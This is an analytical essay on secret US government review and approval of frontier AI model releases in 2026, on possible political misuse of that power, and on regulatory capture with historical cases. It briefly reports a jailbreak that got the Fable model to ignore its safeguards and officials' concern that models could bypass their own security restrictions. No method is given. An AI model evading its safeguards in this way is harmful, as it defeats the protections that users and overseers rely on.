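The clean record is only weak evidence that officials have behaved honestly, because the American and European powers are so new. At the FDA, about five years passed between the 1984 reforms and the first charges, and the case might have taken longer without Mylan, which could see competitors' drugs reaching the market while its own applications waited and had the money to find out why. An AI developer can see when a competitor launches a model, but under the American framework it cannot see how long the competitor's review took.

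## Approval power used for political ends

An official can misuse approval power for political ends without taking a bribe, by holding back a critic's product or hurrying an ally's to market. There may be no payment or gift for an investigator to find, so anyone looking for misuse has to examine the decisions themselves: who got what, how fast, and on what stated grounds. The US government made enough decisions about AI models between June and December 2026 for such an examination to begin, although it made most of them in private.

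### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security holes in software. In June it widened access with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order setting up voluntary reviews, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a directive under its export control powers. The fullest dated account is Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a non-profit group filed in a lawsuit over the new system's secrecy. It alleges that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, and that the government had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model.

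The directive barred foreign nationals from using the two models, even if they lived in the United States. It did not explicitly order a shutdown, but Anthropic said that enforcing the ban was so complex that it had no choice but to withdraw the models altogether, according to a commentary by the Cato Institute. Americans therefore lost access too. It is unclear whether the officials expected that, which matters for judging their motives.

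FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that the government said it was worried the models could bypass their own security restrictions. Cato adds that another private organisation had warned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting Fable to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials beforehand and that they had assured it the model was safe. It also said the government justified the directive with verbal evidence and produced no expert report. The government has published no account of its own against which to check Anthropic's claims.

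Government agencies first chose a limited set of "trusted partners" who could use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, the bureau lifted its controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic had negotiated the terms in private. Fable returned with new guardrails that limit what it can do and switch users to weaker models more often.

The company may have added the new guardrails because officials had a real concern about weak safeguards, or as part of a face-saving deal. Without a published finding, an outsider can't tell whether the changes fixed the fault the officials had in mind.

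### OpenAI's customers, approved one by one

Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. A source told CNN's Gold that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos, and that OpenAI agreed to the request because it saw a limited release as a path to a public one (*White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*).

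OpenAI described the arrangement in two slightly different ways. In its public announcement on 26 June, it said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI picked the partners and only told officials who they were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had written to staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to a report in The Information that Gold cites. Altman added that OpenAI had told the government this was not its preferred long-term arrangement. In public he called the limited launch bad news.

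On 8 July, 12 days after the limited preview, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the progressive Center for American Progress, treats those words as the moment when government approval of releases became normal practice.

The directive to Anthropic came from the Commerce Department, and the request to OpenAI came from the White House. Gold found AI companies confused about who was in charge. The review framework that the June order called for did not exist yet.

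### The trusted partner list

Before June, the companies decided for themselves who got early access to their most capable cyber models, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. On 17 July, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the administration was now dictating who got in. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays the report and the White House's answer that participation is "voluntary".

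A software company on the list can fix security holes early and learn what the next generation of models will do before its competitors find out. Protect Democracy points out that independent and open-source developers seem to have no way to become trusted partners, and that rejected companies cannot learn why officials turned them down.

Three days before CNBC's report, the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where government and industry pool information about security holes. The order required such a clearinghouse, and it is useful because several companies may otherwise find the same hole and tell nobody. But the White House named no participating companies and gave no terms of participation, so GOLD EAGLE adds another group of insiders whose membership the public can't see.

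### A framework that nobody outside could read

The agencies finished the review framework by 1 August. On 4 August White House staff went over it with invited companies, while uninvited companies learned nothing of its contents, Axios reported. In September more than 25 organisations from left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the text. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes their argument that the administration had previewed the framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers, so the biggest laboratories could prepare for rules that everyone else had not seen.

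The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. That day, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, which models the framework covers, who has been able to read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two articles count as criticism from one person.

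Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It narrowed its request in mid-September and was refused on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the government's letter and its list of withheld records, both of which Protect Democracy posted online. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal and reports that it came despite a September agreement.

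The government found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. Even so, the list is informative:

| Withheld record | Length | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages | 31 July 2026 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, which the government identifies as its record on legal authority | 7 pages | 24 May 2026 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model | 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September 2026 |

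The 28 messages nearly settle what "customer by customer" meant. The government says it is withholding them because the names come from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director. The companies therefore appear to have sent in lists of customers, and the government appears to have replied with the ones it had cleared. The first message is dated the day before OpenAI's limited launch, five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were making these decisions before they had written the procedure for them.

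Protect Democracy asked what law allows the government to run the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The government pointed to a draft of the executive order and withheld it as privileged. A president can ask companies for voluntary help without a statute, so the lack of one does not prove the process is illegal. The lack of a statute would matter more if officials used the framework to stop a release. Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) asserts in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the process has no legal authority "of any kind". In its complaint, the group argues more carefully that the government has not identified a statute.

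The government also relies on the exemption for national security secrets, which applies only to properly classified material. But the White House official had described the framework as unclassified in August. Perhaps only parts of it are classified, or perhaps someone classified it later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of the exemptions in the documents it reviewed.

### Politicians move closer to the testing

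On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump said its task was to coordinate federal efforts to keep America's lead in super intelligence, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (Who Will Watch Over Artificial Intelligence?) on the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

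Nothing public gives this group the power to approve a model, but its members hold relevant posts. Bessent's department is one of the lead agencies for the classified benchmarks, and Clayton oversees the intelligence community, which includes the NSA, whose director determines which models the review covers. Because the group's stated job is to keep American AI ahead, it has a reason to dislike delays for any applicant. That would push decisions towards wrongful approval, a different danger from punishing one disfavoured company.

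On 3 December, the administration's AI task force met the signatories of the White House accord on safety controls. The White House said afterwards that officials and companies had together reiterated the government's view that some recent AI discoveries concerning cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat", Reuters reported. The assessment may well be right, but it would carry more weight coming from testers with no stake in reassuring people.

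The federal testing centre, CAISSI, would be the natural place to find such testers. But former officials described to AP a request that its staff report informally to a White House office, which would make misuse harder to trace. When an agency formally overrules its scientists, there is usually a memo, but if a tester mentions a worrying result on the phone and is told it would be better to run the test again, there may be no record of the first result.

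### The case for the government

The government argues first from the models' capabilities, and its critics mostly accept that part of the case. According to Gold, Mythos and Fable had alarmed people on Wall Street as well as in Washington. OpenAI itself reportedly put GPT-5.6 in the same class. If a model can help an attacker break into banks or power companies, it is sensible to let defenders use it first for a few weeks, and officials need to be able to act within hours when someone finds a hole in the model's safeguards.

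Some of the harshest critics concede as much. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that favours AI safety rules, told Gold that governments may certainly recall dangerous AI models if they do so transparently and fairly.

The administration also maintains that participation is voluntary. The June order disclaims any licensing requirement, and when CNN asked about the request to OpenAI, a White House official spoke of continuing to "collaborate" with the labs on shared approaches. OpenAI agreed to the request, and a broad launch followed within two weeks.

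There are also reasons to keep some of this information secret. Foreign spies could use a list of companies with early access to a powerful hacking tool to choose their targets. Customer lists are also commercially sensitive, and a laboratory might stop submitting them if its competitors could see them. These arguments are much weaker for the framework itself, since publishing who decides, on what criteria and within how many days would not reveal any customers or test questions.

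### Why critics call it a licence

The Cato Institute and the Center for American Progress, which disagree about most regulation, both concluded that the United States had acquired a de facto licensing system for AI. Both point to the order of events. The government promised a voluntary scheme, then restricted Anthropic's models within days, and OpenAI then agreed to a request it plainly disliked.

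How much pressure this creates depends on what a company thinks would happen if it refused. Suppose, reusing the $20m a day from the invented bribery example, that a 12-day limited launch costs a developer at most $240m and that an 18-day shutdown costs $360m. If *r* is the chance that refusal brings a shutdown, the developer should agree when:

*r* × $360m > $240m, or *r* > 2/3.

On those figures, the threat would have to be quite credible. But a sudden shutdown probably does more damage per day than a delayed launch, because customers lose a tool they already rely on. If it does three times as much, the shutdown costs $1,080m and the developer should agree whenever *r* is above 22%. A company about to sell shares to the public has even more to lose, and Protect Democracy notes that two leading developers were reportedly preparing very large offerings. So a single directive against one company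 could pressure another to cooperate, even if no official threatened it.

Cato argues that the White House process is worse than formal licensing. It dislikes the FDA's approach, but a law defines the FDA's powers, its decisions rest on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and Congress oversees it. A company facing the White House process has no public standard to meet and no appeal, so it can only negotiate.

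Cato also claims that companies that refuse the "pseudo-voluntary" tests will probably face retaliation. The Anthropic case does little to support this, because Anthropic says it had cooperated with government testers before the directive arrived. If that is right, cooperation did not protect the company, which is perhaps more unsettling. The case is then better evidence that the government is unpredictable than that it punishes refusal.

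The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples of favouritism. The government could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while leaving out its Democratic counterpart, or it could hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president or his family had invested. Because of the secrecy of the current arrangements, neither would necessarily come to light.

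### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Much of the suspicion about the June directive comes from an earlier dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's models. Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In early March 2026 the department designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two different laws, which let the government keep its products out of defence work. FedScoop reports that on 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied the company due process. She noted that the government was discussing the use of Mythos in sensitive work at the same time, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one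 to uphold the designation made under the other law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law is broader, and that the majority thought a supplier could "manipulate" a product by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. The court also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process arguments, and the company has challenged the ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the California injunction and the other designation both stand for now. Both rulings concern what the government buys, and neither decides whether the export control directive was lawful.

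### Comparing like with like

A history of hostility gives officials a motive, but they might have restricted Fable 5 without one. The natural test is to compare its treatment with that of a similar model from a company on better terms with the government. GPT-5.6 is the obvious candidate because it came out the same month and was reportedly of similar ability.

| | Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 |
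|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Export control directive from the Commerce Department | Request from the White House |
| Timing | After users already had access | Before launch |
| Notice | Ninety minutes, as Protect Democracy alleges | Enough to prepare a limited launch |
| Immediate effect | Nobody could use the models | Approved partners could use the model |
| Time to wider release | 18 days | 12 days to reported clearance |

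Anthropic fared worse than OpenAI on every point of comparison. Most of the differences have an innocent explanation, though the pattern looks suspicious. Fable 5 was already publicly available, and someone had claimed to have found a way around its safeguards, so officials had more reason to hurry and nothing to gain from asking for a limited launch. OpenAI went second and could learn from Anthropic's experience. The eventual delays were also fairly similar, which does not suggest a campaign to keep one company off the market.

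For stronger evidence, an investigator would need to compare cases in which any innocent explanation applies equally to both. The ideal pair would be two models with the same benchmark results and the same known faults, submitted at about the same time, whose makers differ only in their relations with the president. Such a pair may exist in the NSA's files, but outsiders can't look for it while the scores are secret.

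Specific written criteria also make politically motivated decisions easier to detect. If a rule requires officials to restrict any model that completes a particular cyber test, anyone who knows the score can predict the decision, and officials would need to explain a different one. Vague criteria make this check impossible because almost any decision fits them. Officials who record their reasons before learning who the applicant is also have much less room to invent reasons afterwards, although in an industry this small the testers would probably recognise a model within minutes.

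Small numbers weaken all such comparisons. Suppose six developers apply for clearance, three have donated to the president's party and three to his opponents, and officials hold up three of the six models. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so if politics played no part and each choice was equally likely, officials would hold up exactly the three opposition donors one time in 20. That pattern would be suspicious but far from conclusive. The comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI involves only two companies, so the disfavoured one would get the worse treatment half the time by chance.

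### Tariff exemptions as a worked case

Trade policy offers a much larger sample. When the first Trump administration put tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, it let importers apply for exemptions for particular products. An exemption saved importers a great deal of money, and the Office of the US Trade Representative, which handled the applications, had wide discretion. Its stated criteria were whether the product was available outside China, whether the tariff would cause severe economic harm, and whether the product was strategically important to Chinese industrial programmes. These left plenty of room for argument about what counted as severe harm.

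*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (2025), by the finance economists Veljko Fotak, Hye Seung Lee, William Megginson and Jesus Salas, examines how the office used that discretion. The economists collected about 7,000 applications linked to publicly traded companies, and the office approved roughly 15% of them. American companies' political action committees must report their donations to candidates, so they could match each application to the applicant's donations. They estimated how the chance of approval changed with donations to each party, allowing for other differences between the companies.

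Companies that had invested more in ties to Republicans were more likely to get their exemptions, while those that had given to Democrats were less likely to. Salas has put the odds at roughly one in five for the first group and one in ten for the second. The paper describes the process as an effective "spoils system" that let the administration reward its friends and punish its enemies.

The most telling result is that giving to Democrats made success less likely, which the quality of companies' applications does not easily explain. Large, well-organised companies tend both to donate and to hire good trade lawyers, who write better applications, but that would produce a benefit from all political spending. The economists also looked at spending from before and early in the administration, so companies were not simply thanking officials for exemptions they had already received.

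The study still has limits. Companies that support Republicans may differ from others in ways that the data don't capture. For example, a manufacturer with factories in Republican states might donate to Republicans and also have a stronger case that a tariff would lead to job losses. The sample covers listed companies, so it is a poor guide to how small importers fared. A statistical pattern over thousands of applications also can't identify a single corrupt decision or the person who made it. A senior official may have given instructions, members of Congress may have written more letters for their donors, or junior staff may have guessed what their superiors would like. These explanations call for different remedies, and only the first would be a clear case of abuse by the people in charge.

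It is possible to work out roughly how much data such a study needs. Suppose that the true approval rates are 20% for one group and 10% for the other. By the usual conventions, an investigator wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm and at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of applications needed in each group is then about:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196.

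So the investigator needs nearly 400 applications in total, and more after allowing for differences between companies. Frontier developers will not produce that many releases in any reasonable time. A bias as large as the one in the tariff study could therefore affect approval decisions for many years without anyone being able to show it statistically.

The trusted partner decisions are more promising. If each of the 28 withheld messages answered a list of a few dozen customers, they would cover several hundred decisions. An investigator could compare customers of similar size in the same industry, such as two regional banks on the same list, and check whether those that officials approved had given more to the president's party than those they refused. The investigator would also need the original lists, which the government is treating as confidential, because the messages name only the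 approved customers. An inspector general or a congressional committee with security clearances could make the comparison without publishing any names.

### What officials own

Like donations, an official's own investments may link a company to a decision. The best-documented example is David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump appointed as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks still held stakes in hundreds of technology companies, more than 400 of which had some connection to AI. The White House had given him ethics waivers that let him work on these subjects despite his holdings. Sacks dismissed the story, and his spokeswoman said he had followed the ethics rules and that the claim of a conflict of interest was false.

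The article shows that American ethics rules can allow an official to shape AI policy while holding many AI investments, as long as the government judges the conflict acceptable. Sacks had so many stakes that nearly every decision about AI would help some of his companies and perhaps hurt others, which makes it difficult to say what his financial interest was. Because the article came out half a year before the directive to Anthropic, it cannot show that his investments influenced any of the 2026 decisions.

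Neither Cato nor the Center for American Progress names an official who owned part of a company whose model the government restricted or cleared, though both had every reason to. Clayton, Bessent and Vance all worked in finance, investment or corporate law before taking their present jobs, but their past careers don't show what they own today. To judge whether an official had a conflict of interest, an outsider would need to compare the official's current holdings with the decisions that official took part in. Senior officials have to disclose their holdings, but the public does not know who took part in which review.

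### Opportunity, arbitrariness or abuse

There is strong evidence that officials have the opportunity to use approval power for political ends. They can decide who gets early access to very valuable products, they have done so repeatedly, and they have withheld both the procedure and the results.

There is also good evidence that officials acted arbitrarily, at least in the everyday sense of the word. They used an export control power in a way that nobody in the industry had expected, gave one company ninety minutes' notice, and began clearing customers before they had a framework for doing it. Some of this was probably improvisation by people responding in a hurry to a new kind of risk. That explanation was reasonable in June but much weaker by the end of October, when the government had a finished framework and refused to release any of its seven pages. The rulings on the supply chain designations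 do not settle whether the directive was arbitrary in the legal sense.

Nobody has proven political abuse of the power to approve models. Judge Lin's ruling comes closest, since it found that the same administration had retaliated against the same company a few months before the June directive. That finding should be considered when judging the directive. But the appeals court considered a parallel decision by the same department lawful, and the directive had a plausible security reason. The restrictions on OpenAI are also evidence against revenge alone as the explanation, because OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the government and still could not launch its model when it wanted to.

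## Regulators who depend on the firms they regulate

A regulator can adopt the views of the firms it regulates without taking bribes or receiving improper orders. Social scientists have described four routes to this kind of capture. Firms can organise better than the public does. They can control the information and experts that a regulator needs. Their industry can offer the regulator's staff the prospect of better jobs. Officials can also come to see the people at these firms as the kind whose judgement a sensible official would trust.

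### How firms win without paying anyone

George Stigler set out the argument about organisation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article on regulating new technology, quotes his best-known claim, that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. Stigler thought industries wanted subsidies, fixed prices, restrictions on substitutes and barriers to new competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could run a major American airline and had not approved a new one since its creation in 1938.

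The theory depends on each firm having far more at stake than each member of the public. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five AI developers $100m a year and would be worth $10 a year to each of 100 million people. The public would gain $1bn a year and the industry would lose $500m, so the rule is worth having. But each developer could sensibly spend millions of dollars fighting it, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to defend $10. Five companies can also organize a joint campaign more easily than 100 million people can.

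Firms also have the advantage of knowing more about their models than regulators do. A government tester may need the developer's logs, computers and engineers to understand how a model behaved during a long task. Even without lying, the developer can choose what to explain well and what to leave out. *Law Proofing the Future* lists fast innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources as conditions that encourage capture, and finds all three in AI. The article uses this to warn lawmakers against hasty rules, but one could equally conclude that governments should hire more experts.

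The prospect of a job at a firm can influence officials even if they have no agreement with it. The threat of dismissal, which deters corruption in Becker and Stigler's model, would do little to deter a government tester whom a laboratory would pay three times as much. An investigator looking for a bribe would find none if the tester had only avoided annoying a possible employer.

The law professor James Kwak described the fourth route in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013). He argued that regulators pick up views from people they identify with, people they regard as their social or intellectual superiors, and people they know. These influences matter most when a question is complicated and the evidence is inconclusive. A bank supervisor in 2005 might have accepted that large banks could manage their own risks because clever, successful people in the supervisor's circle all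 believed it. Kwak recognised that this kind of influence is hard to tell apart from honest persuasion, since the supervisor may have heard the argument and found it convincing.

### What counts as proof

Kwak's essay appeared in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, and the historian David Moss. They complained that writers often inferred capture from the mere fact that an industry liked a decision. To prove it, they argued, an investigator has to do three things:

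- define the public interest in a way that evidence could contradict
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry meant to cause this shift and took actions that plausibly did so.

Suppose the NSA raised its threshold for covered models after laboratories complained, and three models escaped review as a result. The public would have lost protection if one of them had a capability the review was meant to catch. If all three were harmless, the old threshold may have been too low. An investigator would then have to find out whether the agency raised it because of the complaints or because of its own tests. While the threshold is secret, an outsider can't even tell which models escaped review.

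A definition of capture that requires intent fits cultural capture poorly. A laboratory's engineers can shape a regulator's outlook by being knowledgeable and pleasant to work with, even if they are not trying to weaken any rule. An investigator who looks only for a deliberate campaign would miss this. But if the definition does not require intent, almost any agreement between officials and companies could look like capture.

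Carpenter and Moss also distinguished two kinds of capture. In the first, firms want strict regulation because it keeps out rivals, as Stigler's airlines did. The second is corrosive capture, in which firms weaken the rules that protect the public from them. Repealing rules helps against the first kind but gives firms engaged in corrosive capture what they wanted. Carpenter and Moss also thought that capture was usually partial, so the public could still be better off with a captured regulator than with none.

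### Boeing employees who certified Boeing's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of airliner before American airlines can fly passengers in it. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking, because they know the aircraft and the agency lacks the staff. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8bn to do all the work itself.

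The FAA used to individually appoint the Boeing employees who did certification work on its behalf, and they dealt with the agency directly. From 2009 Boeing chose them itself, and they reported to Boeing managers. During the development of the 737 MAX, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 of these employees.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to lift the nose in certain manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In its early form, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty sensor could activate it.

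The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing this change. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but the agency's main certification engineers and the people who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they did not. By then the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing.

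A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false sensor reading caused MCAS to force the nose down repeatedly. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet might have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the fault wasn't fixed. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

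An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegated engineers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, which the House transportation committee later obtained, 39% of respondents said they had perceived such pressure. In its 2020 final report, the committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists, for example over protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris.

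This is good evidence of dependence, but part of the failure was deception. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled FAA staff about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only pilot charged. Deceiving a regulator is different from capturing it, although the FAA was easier to deceive after handing over so much of the checking. Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the employees manufacturers choose for delegated work, and by banning interference with those employees.

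Reviewers of AI models could easily face a version of the MCAS problem, because developers also change their models after testing. If the testers don't hear about a change, they will be vouching for a model that is no longer in use.

### A nuclear regulator led by its industry

When a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi power station on 11 March 2011, three reactors lost cooling and melted down. Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was responsible for the plant's safety. It belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power.

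An independent commission appointed by the Japanese parliament and led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the Fukushima nuclear accident "manmade" in its 2012 report. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO. The regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electric power, but TEPCO had not taken the necessary precautions and the regulators had not made it do so.

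According to the commission, the industry had come to lead its regulators because it knew more than they did. In the early 1990s, officials decided that power stations didn't need to prepare for a long loss of all electricity, and then asked the operators to write the justification. The operators' trade association also pressed regulators to soften or delay new requirements, partly because stricter standards might help people suing to close existing reactors.

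Regulators had their own reasons to go along with this. They had already approved the reactors, and announcing a serious new danger would have raised awkward questions about those approvals. The same could happen in AI without any lobbying. An office that cleared a model in March might be reluctant in June to accept a test showing that it should have refused.

TEPCO also controlled when the regulator learned of bad news. In 2008 its staff calculated that a tsunami at the site could reach 15.7 metres, well above the ground on which the reactors that were later damaged stood. The company did not give the regulator that figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

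The report satisfies much of Carpenter and Moss's test because it documents what the industry wanted, how it pursued this and what regulators did next. It is less certain that tougher regulation would have prevented the meltdowns. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives, after lower courts had doubted that the two could have foreseen such a tsunami clearly enough to justify shutting the plant. But the courts were deciding criminal guilt, and a regulator can demand a sea wall or waterproof generators on much weaker evidence.

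In his introduction to the English version, Kurokawa partly blamed Japanese habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. Critics objected that this let particular people and institutions off too lightly. The FAA's similar dependence on Boeing, in a very different culture, suggests that they had a point. Japan replaced the agency in September 2012 with a new regulator outside the economy ministry.

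### Inspectors who work inside the firm

A regulator can rely less on documents by stationing staff at the firm. These staff see more, but they also spend their days with the people they are judging. Embedded evaluators at AI laboratories will face the same difficulty.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York kept teams of examiners at the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim interviewed about two dozen people. His confidential 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks, feared contradicting their superiors and waited for consensus before raising a concern. One employee told him they had seen capture within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended hiring people who were willing to speak up.

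Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 as part of a new group of specialists and examined Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and her superiors pressed her to change that finding. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts. In one, a senior supervisor called a Goldman transaction with the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". The examiners then questioned Goldman about it quite gently.

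The New York Fed denied dismissing Segarra for her findings, and Goldman said it did have policies on conflicts. A judge threw out her lawsuit without resolving the factual dispute, ruling that the law she relied on didn't cover her complaint. The recordings show how some supervisors talked at one bank, and Beim's report gives them more weight because he found a similar reluctance before Segarra arrived.

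The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also stations inspectors on site, normally at least two at each nuclear power station, with free access to the plant. It moves them after at most seven years and sends managers to check whether they are still objective. Rotation limits how close an inspector can get to the staff, but it also removes someone who knows that plant's equipment and poor working practices.

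Rotating inspectors did not prevent a near miss at the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio. In late 2001 the NRC suspected that reactors like the one there had cracks in nozzles on top of the reactor vessel. NRC staff wanted the plant inspected by the end of December, but the agency let the owner keep running it until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a large cavity in the steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the reactor's cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. The managers who agreed to the delay worked at headquarters, so rotating the inspectors in Ohio could make no difference.

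Nobody has run an experiment on rotating resident inspectors, so the comparison between banks and reactors can't isolate the effect of rotation. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), a study of American banks by the economists Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, comes closer to showing that the choice of overseer matters. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so the study could compare how they rated the same bank. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State officials seem to have worried more about the local economy, and some had fewer resources, so this kind of leniency doesn't require improper contact with a bank.

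### The prospect of a better job

The revolving door, or movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it judges, could make officials either softer or stricter. Suppose, with invented figures, that a job at a laboratory would earn a government tester an extra $1.5m over a career. If a lenient report raised the chance of an offer from 10% to 15%, it would be worth $75,000 to the tester on average. But if the laboratory wanted people who were good at finding faults, a damaging report might raise the chance by just as much.

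In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found evidence that US patent examiners were more lenient toward law firms that later hired them. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many later join law firms that file applications for inventors. Tabakovic and Wollmann linked examiners' decisions to their later careers and compared how the same examiners treated applications from their future employers and from other firms.

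Examiners granted roughly 13% to 18% more patents to the firms that later hired them. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested whether this was because examiners joined firms they admired and those firms filed better applications. They found that examiners were also generous to firms that might have hired them but didn't, including firms near their old colleges, where they might want to live. The effect was largest in years when the firms were recruiting. The extra patents also attracted fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the inventions were weaker.

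The evidence doesn't prove that any particular examiner traded a patent for a job, and Tabakovic and Wollmann called their results only suggestive of capture. But familiarity with a firm can't easily explain leniency towards firms where the examiner never worked.

Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal found nearly the opposite at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American securities law. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), they followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. They judged toughness by how much of investors' losses the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. On average, lawyers who later joined private law firms had pursued their cases more aggressively. The researchers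 also found some signs of leniency in smaller groups of lawyers, including those who worked in Washington.

The SEC sample contains only cases that reached court, so the study would have missed any investigation that a lawyer dropped before filing to please a future employer. Still, the two jobs plausibly reward different behaviour. A firm that files patents gains directly from a friendly examiner, and few people look closely at a single patent. Firms that defend companies against the SEC want lawyers who know how the SEC wins, and can see from court records who is good at winning.

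Like the SEC lawyers, AI testers can improve their job prospects by being strict. Laboratories pay well for people who can break a model's safeguards, so a tester who finds a serious fault and publishes it has a stronger CV. An official who negotiates release dates or trusted partners in private can't advertise strictness in the same way, and might gain more from being easy to deal with. Cooling-off periods delay both groups from taking industry jobs, so a rule aimed at lenient negotiators could also discourage skilled testers from working for government.

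### What researchers have found about AI companies' influence

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in government, research and civil society about how companies were trying to shape American policy. Kevin Wei conducted the interviews in January and February 2024. None of the experts worked for a company that developed general-purpose models.

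| How companies exert influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
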